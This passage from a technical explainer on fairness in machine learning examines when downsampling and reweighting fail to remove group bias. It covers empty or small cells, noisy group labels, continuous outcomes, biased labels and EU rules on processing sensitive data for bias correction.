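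Yu and colleagues also tested two methods that delete examples. One deletes examples on which models trained on separate groups disagree, and the other deletes those whose predicted class changes when the protected attribute changes. Neither is designed to equalise the groups' base rates, and on the census data they left the gap at 18 and 19 points, about the same as with no treatment. The paper's conclusion that removing training data does not help to achieve equalised odds therefore does not extend to downsampling.

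### Separate cut-offs as an alternative

If Kamiran–Calders weights act like cut-offs of 57% and 48%, an engineer could leave the training data unchanged and choose the cut-offs directly. In Ionescu and colleagues' simulation, the unweighted model missed 30.7% of the minority's cases and about 41% of the majority's. Lowering only the majority's cut-off until the two rates matched would find about 103 more cases per 10,000 members of the majority without missing any more in the minority, but it would also raise more false alarms in the majority. The predicted risks would stay calibrated because only the decision rule changes. Ionescu and colleagues suggest group-specific cut-offs for this purpose but did not test them. Separate cut-offs require knowing each person's group when making the decision, as did the weighted models in these simulations, which took group membership as an input.

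## When does neither method work?

Downsampling and reweighting change only how much each cell counts in training. Neither can help if a cell has no examples, if the engineer doesn't know which cell an example belongs to, or if the bias comes from something other than the sizes of the cells.

### Empty cells

Suppose the employer had never accepted anyone from group B. Its records would show 480 acceptances and 320 rejections in group A, and 140 rejections in group B. Equalising the groups within the accepted class would leave nobody in it. Downsampling shrinks every class by the same proportion, so it would delete all the rejected applicants too. Han and colleagues warn in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* that a single empty cell leaves the method with no training data.

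Reweighting fails less visibly than downsampling when group B has no accepted applicants. The formula divides by zero for that empty cell, but software that computes weights only for existing records never performs that division, so training runs normally. Group B's rejected applicants would get a Kamiran–Calders weight of 0.49, but every record from group B would still be a rejection, and group membership would still predict the outcome. Duplicating examples doesn't help either, because there are no accepted applicants from group B to copy.

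These failures don't occur when a cell has a few examples, but the large weights on those examples make the results very noisy, as the effective sample sizes showed.

### Several protected attributes

Small cells become common when an engineer tries to protect several attributes at once. With C classes and k attributes that each take two values, there are C × 2^k cells. Bios has 56 cells with gender alone and would have 896 with five such attributes.

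The table shows joint balance on Bios with up to two invented attributes added. Each invented attribute applies to 10% of people, regardless of their gender, occupation or other attributes. In the first row, the smallest cell is the 88 female rappers. Later rows use the smallest cell's expected size.

| Attributes | Cells | Smallest cell | Its weight | Biographies left after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
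| Gender | 56 | 88 | 52 | 4,928 |
| Gender and one more | 112 | 9 | 255 | 1,008 |
| Gender and two more | 224 | 1 | 1,149 | 224 |

In the last row, deletion would leave eight biographies per occupation, and the smallest cell has a 41% chance of being empty. Han and colleagues conclude that resampling and reweighting may be unsuitable for combinations of attributes.

Balancing each attribute separately requires far fewer cells, but it can miss bias against people with a particular combination of attributes. Suppose an employer accepts 50 young men and 50 older women, and rejects 50 older men and 50 young women. Half of the accepted applicants are women and half are young, and the same is true of the rejected applicants. Both attributes are therefore balanced, even though the employer rejected every young woman.

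### Merging, capping and partial balancing

An engineer can merge small cells when calculating the weights and still train on the original classes. This works if the merged classes have similar proportions of each group. For example, women are 10% of the rappers in Bios and 14% of the DJs. Balancing gender across the two occupations together would raise those shares to 44% and 55%, close to the target of 50%.

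Reweighting merged classes achieves almost nothing when their imbalances are opposite. Nurses and surgeons together are 59% women, so the weights would be close to one. Women's share of the nurses would fall from 91% to 87%, and their share of the surgeons would fall from 15% to 11%, which is further from balance.

Capping the weights limits the noise but leaves the smallest cells far below the weight they need. With a cap of 10, the single biography in the last row of the table would get less than a hundredth of the weight that joint balance requires. Partial balancing does less to reduce extreme weights, since going halfway to the target would still give that biography a weight of 575. None of these methods can add data to an empty cell, so the engineer has to collect more examples or accept a model trained without any examples of those people.

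### Continuous outcomes

Cells are harder to define when a model predicts a number, because two examples may never share the same value. The usual solution is to divide the range of outcomes into bins and treat each bin as a class.

Han and colleagues tried this on 2,883 Facebook posts with scores for emotional arousal, using four bins and the gender of each post's author. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual scores, the average error, and the difference in average error between men and women.

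| Method | Correlation | Average error | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| Downsampling | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| Reweighting | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| Null-space projection | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.03 |

After downsampling, the model was about as accurate as one that gives every post the same score. It had a slightly smaller difference between men and women than the untreated model, so this useless model would have looked like an improvement on a fairness measure alone. Reweighting changed almost nothing. Null-space projection, which doesn't use the outcome and so needs no bins, did better on every measure in the table.

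Han and colleagues attribute the failure of downsampling to very uneven cell sizes. This is somewhat surprising because men and women wrote almost equal numbers of posts, and four equal bins would average about 290 training posts per cell. Reweighting should also have given a nearly empty cell a very large weight, yet it had little effect. Tied scores could have made the bins uneven, but the downsampling run may instead have had some other fault.

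*FairReweighing* avoids bins by estimating densities, which measure how common values are in the region around each example. It extends the Kamiran–Calders formula to

w(a,y) = ρ(a) × ρ(y) / ρ(a,y),

where a is the protected attribute, y is the outcome and ρ is the estimated density. One version counts the examples within a fixed distance. The other places a small bell curve on each example and adds up the curves. Both also work for continuous attributes, such as age.

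The paper proves that these weights make predictions independent of the protected attribute among people with the same outcome, at least on the training data. The proof assumes that people with the same outcome have the same distribution of other features in every group. Under that assumption, weighting removes the group's influence, so predictions depend only on those other features and also have the same distribution in every group at a given outcome.

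Real data often break this assumption, but the method still helped in tests with linear regression. The table shows the version that counts neighbours. The density ratio compares how likely the groups are to get a given prediction when their actual outcomes are the same, and its ideal value is 1. R² is the share of variation in outcomes that the model explains.

| Task and attribute | Density ratio | R² |
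|---|---|---|
| Jump height (synthetic), gender | 1.58 → 1.08 | 0.59 → 0.58 |
| Law students' grades, race | 1.24 → 1.03 | 0.53 → 0.54 |
| Communities' crime rates, race | 1.58 → 1.10 | 0.63 → 0.56 |

The synthetic test is an easy case. Its formulas give men and women who jump equally high the same average height, so the data nearly satisfy the assumption.

The method can also handle several attributes at once. In the crime data, balancing the percentages of Black, White and Asian residents together reduced the paper's measure of dependence from 0.201 to 0.051 for the Black percentage and from 0.274 to 0.048 for the White percentage, while R² fell from 0.64 to 0.53. Dependence was already close to zero for the Asian percentage. Density estimates still become unreliable where examples are sparse, so small cells remain a problem, though a lesser one. The paper doesn't test deleting records,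 which an engineer could do by keeping each record with a probability proportional to its weight.

### Missing or wrong group labels

Both methods require a group label for each training example. Many datasets don't include these labels, so engineers infer them from other information, such as names. Bios and Moji also use inferred labels. Moji's are based on dialect, so a balanced version has equal amounts of the two dialects, but not necessarily equal numbers of Black and White authors.

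Errors in these labels weaken balancing more than one might expect. Suppose the employer infers group membership and gets it wrong equally often for both groups. The table shows group B's true share of each class after the employer balances the inferred groups. Deleting examples and weighting them give the same result on average.

| Treatment | Group B's share of accepted | Group B's share of rejected |
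|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 11% | 30% |
| Balancing with correct labels | 50% | 50% |
| Balancing with 5% of labels wrong | 36% | 46% |
| Balancing with 20% of labels wrong | 18% | 37% |

The effect is large because group A has eight times as many accepted applicants as group B. If 20% of group labels are wrong, the accepted applicants labeled as group B include 96 members of group A and only 48 members of group B, so most of the extra weight goes to members of group A.

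The same errors also make the gap between groups look smaller in testing. If the model recognises 80% of suitable applicants in group A and 60% in group B, the true gap is 20 points. With 20% of the group labels wrong, the measured gap would be about 6 points. Checking a small sample against reliable labels, such as people's own descriptions of themselves, would reveal the difference.

Missing group labels cause a similar problem. Dropping the unlabelled records can distort the cells if people who decline to give their group differ from those who answer. Treating "unknown" as another group keeps the records, but it adds a cell to every class and mixes people from the groups the engineer wants to compare.

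Equalising only the classes requires no group labels in training, but in the four-benchmark comparison it worked less well on average than equalising the cells.

### What EU law allows

Collecting group labels can also be legally difficult. European data protection law gives special protection to data on race or ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and several other characteristics. Data on sex and age is covered only by the ordinary rules.

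The EU AI Act's *Article 4a* lets developers of high-risk AI systems process specially protected data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the developer documents that access.
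- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The developer deletes the data after correcting the bias or at the end of the retention period, whichever comes first.
- The developer records why the processing was necessary and why other data would not do.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems and models. According to the regulation, biased tools for assessing permit or licence applications, for example, can keep some groups from public services. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The extension allows but doesn't require these organisations to look for and correct bias.

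The deletion rule may complicate reweighting. In the employer's data, an accepted applicant with a conditional balance weight of 4.50 must belong to group B, so the saved weights reveal everyone's group. The employer would probably have to delete the weights along with the labels, and would need the labels again to rebalance new data. A downsampled dataset reveals less, because it doesn't attach a weight to each person.

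### Bias that remains after balancing

A balanced dataset can produce a biased model even with correct labels and plenty of data in every cell. Wang and colleagues tested this in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* by training a second model to guess the gender of the people in a photograph from the first model's scores for objects or activities. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. They also measured how accurately gender could be guessed from the true labels, after adding random errors until those labels were as inaccurate as the first model's predictions. They call the difference between the two accuracies bias amplification.

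The table shows the results of deleting photographs to limit the ratio between men and women for each label. The precision column gives mean average precision, which measures how well the first model recognises objects or activities.

| Dataset and limit | Gender guessed from true labels | Gender guessed from model | Bias amplification | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, no limit | 67.7% | 70.5% | 9.9 | 58.2% |
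| COCO, 2 to 1 | 56.8% | 64.5% | 9.7 | 56.2% |
| COCO, equal | 53.2% | 63.2% | 10.4 | 48.2% |
| imSitu, no limit | 68.3% | 76.9% | 20.5 | 41.0% |
| imSitu, 2 to 1 | 68.2% | 75.5% | 19.7 | 37.5% |
| imSitu, equal | 54.0% | 74.8% | 21.6 | 34.6% |

(The first column uses the true labels without added errors, so subtracting it from the second doesn't give the amplification.)

Balancing made the true labels almost useless for guessing gender, but gender could still be guessed from the models' scores, and amplification barely changed. Partial balancing did not reduce amplification much either. On imSitu, it also did not make the true labels less informative about gender, since a 2-to-1 ratio still allows a correct guess two times in three.

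Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on features that nobody had labelled. For example, a dataset might contain equal numbers of men and women cooking, but children might appear in many of the cooking photographs. A model could then associate children with cooking. If children appear with women more often than with men elsewhere in the data, the model would wrongly label more women than men as cooking.

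The amplification column makes the results look worse than they are. On COCO, guesses of gender from the model's scores became 7 points less accurate after balancing, but amplification stayed the same because the baseline fell too. Amplification may also be overstated, because it compares guesses from the model's detailed scores with guesses from yes-or-no labels, which carry less information. A model whose scores reveal gender also doesn't necessarily make more errors on one gender, since its true positive rates could still be equal.

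Changing the model through adversarial training worked better than changing the data. Without any balancing, it cut amplification to 4.6 on COCO and 6.6 on imSitu, and precision fell by only about two points on each. Fully balancing the data as well cut amplification further, to 2.5 and 4.6, but precision fell to 43.7% and 30.8%.

### When balancing removes the dependence

In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) work out conditions under which balancing is enough. They study the Kamiran–Calders target, which they call joint balancing, and divide the input into a part related only to the class, a part related only to the group, and a part related to both. In a wildlife photograph, these might be the animal's shape, the background, and the animal's fur colour, which can depend on both species and habitat.

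Balancing works if two conditions hold in the original data:

1. Within each class, the part that relates only to the class has the same distribution in every group.
2. Within each group, the other two parts say nothing about the class or about the first part.

The best possible model for the balanced data then uses only the first part, and its average loss stays the same even if the association between group and class changes. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A trained model must also come close to the best possible one.

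In Bios, "she" probably satisfies the second condition, because it adds little information about a person's occupation once their gender is known. A phrase like "women's health" probably doesn't, because it can indicate both a doctor's gender and her specialty.

Schrouff and colleagues tested simple cases by adding coloured noise to images of handwritten digits. The model had to tell small digits from large ones, and the colour marked the group. They also used product reviews, marking the group by adding a meaningless ending to common words. The second column of the table shows accuracy on data with the same distribution as the training data. The last two columns show results on data without the association.

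| Training data | Accuracy, same distribution | Accuracy, no association | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, unbalanced | 93.7% | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Digits, balanced | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Digits, balanced, with a second attribute | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Digits, balanced, colour depends on class too | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% |
| Reviews, balanced | 57.4% | 58.3% | 39.9% |

Balancing worked very well in the simple case, with colour as the only attribute. It failed when the team added a second attribute, a green cross on the left or right of the image, but still balanced only the colour. The cross remained associated with the class, so the model could use it as a shortcut. This resembles Wang and colleagues' example of children in cooking photographs.

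In the fourth row, the noise was blue if an image belonged to class A or had the group attribute, and red otherwise. Suppose all four combinations of class and attribute are equally common. Class and attribute are then independent, but red noise always indicates class B, and blue noise correctly indicates class A for two of the three combinations that have it. Colour is therefore still a useful shortcut, and it misleads the model about class B images that have the attribute. No weighting of the combinations can prevent this as long as each keeps some weight, because the problem is what the images within each combination look like.

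On the celebrity photographs, balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%, still well below the average accuracy of 83.9%. Starting from a pretrained network raised both figures but did not clearly make the error rates more equal. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that other attributes associated with hair colour are responsible, though they found no single strong one.

### Features that are less informative for one group

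A model can also make more errors on one group because its inputs describe that group less well. Suppose a test score separates suitable from unsuitable applicants by two standard deviations in group A but by only one in group B. If each group had equal numbers of suitable and unsuitable applicants, the model would correctly classify 84% of group A and 69% of group B using the best cut-off for each. If the best cut-off is the same for both groups, changing the weights would not help group B. The employer would need a test that works better for group B.

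Something similar may explain a result on Moji, where Han and colleagues found that an untreated classifier was less fair when trained on exactly balanced tweets than when African American English made up 40% of the happy tweets and 60% of the sad ones. Equal cell sizes are therefore not necessarily the fairest setting. The balanced classifier apparently still leaned in one direction, and a small imbalance the other way offset it. The classifier's frozen text representation may have captured mood less well in one dialect, but the study didn't test this.

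Giving the model the group label can help it learn different patterns for each group, but only if the data are balanced. In *Balancing out Bias*, group-specific layers narrowed the gap on balanced Moji data. On the original data, they widened it from 31.0 to 65.2 points and cut accuracy from 71.6% to 64.8%, probably because the network could predict mood directly from dialect.

### Biased labels

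Balancing can only partly correct labels that record unfair decisions. Suppose two groups are equal in size and half of each is qualified. An employer accepted 90% of the qualified and 50% of the unqualified applicants from group A, but only 50% and 10% from group B. The table shows how Kamiran–Calders weights change the acceptance rates in the training data.

| Applicants | Original acceptance rate | Weighted acceptance rate |
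|---|---|---|
| Group A, qualified | 90% | 79% |
| Group A, unqualified | 50% | 30% |
| Group B, qualified | 50% | 70% |
| Group B, unqualified | 10% | 21% |

The weights still leave a difference of about 9 points between equally qualified applicants, down from 40. They also create an association between group and qualification, because qualified applicants now carry 40% of group A's weight and 60% of group B's.

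This side effect can interfere with other remedies. An engineer might add a penalty that makes predictions independent of group. On the original data, a model could satisfy the penalty and still rely fully on qualifications, since both groups are equally qualified, but on the balanced data the penalty would discourage the model from using qualifications. Schrouff and colleagues observed this conflict with the product reviews, where the text influences the label in the same way. When they trained on the original data, a penalty of this kind kept accuracy steady across different associations. When they trained on balanced data, moderate penalties made accuracy less steady, and accuracy was lower overall.

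Biased labels also distort the usual fairness measures. *FairReweighing* notes that a model with equal error rates can still inherit the bias of the people who made the original decisions. In the example, a model that accepted all the qualified applicants and no others would treat both groups alike. But its true positive rate, measured against the employer's past decisions, would be 64% for group A and 83% for group B, so it would fail an equal opportunity test.
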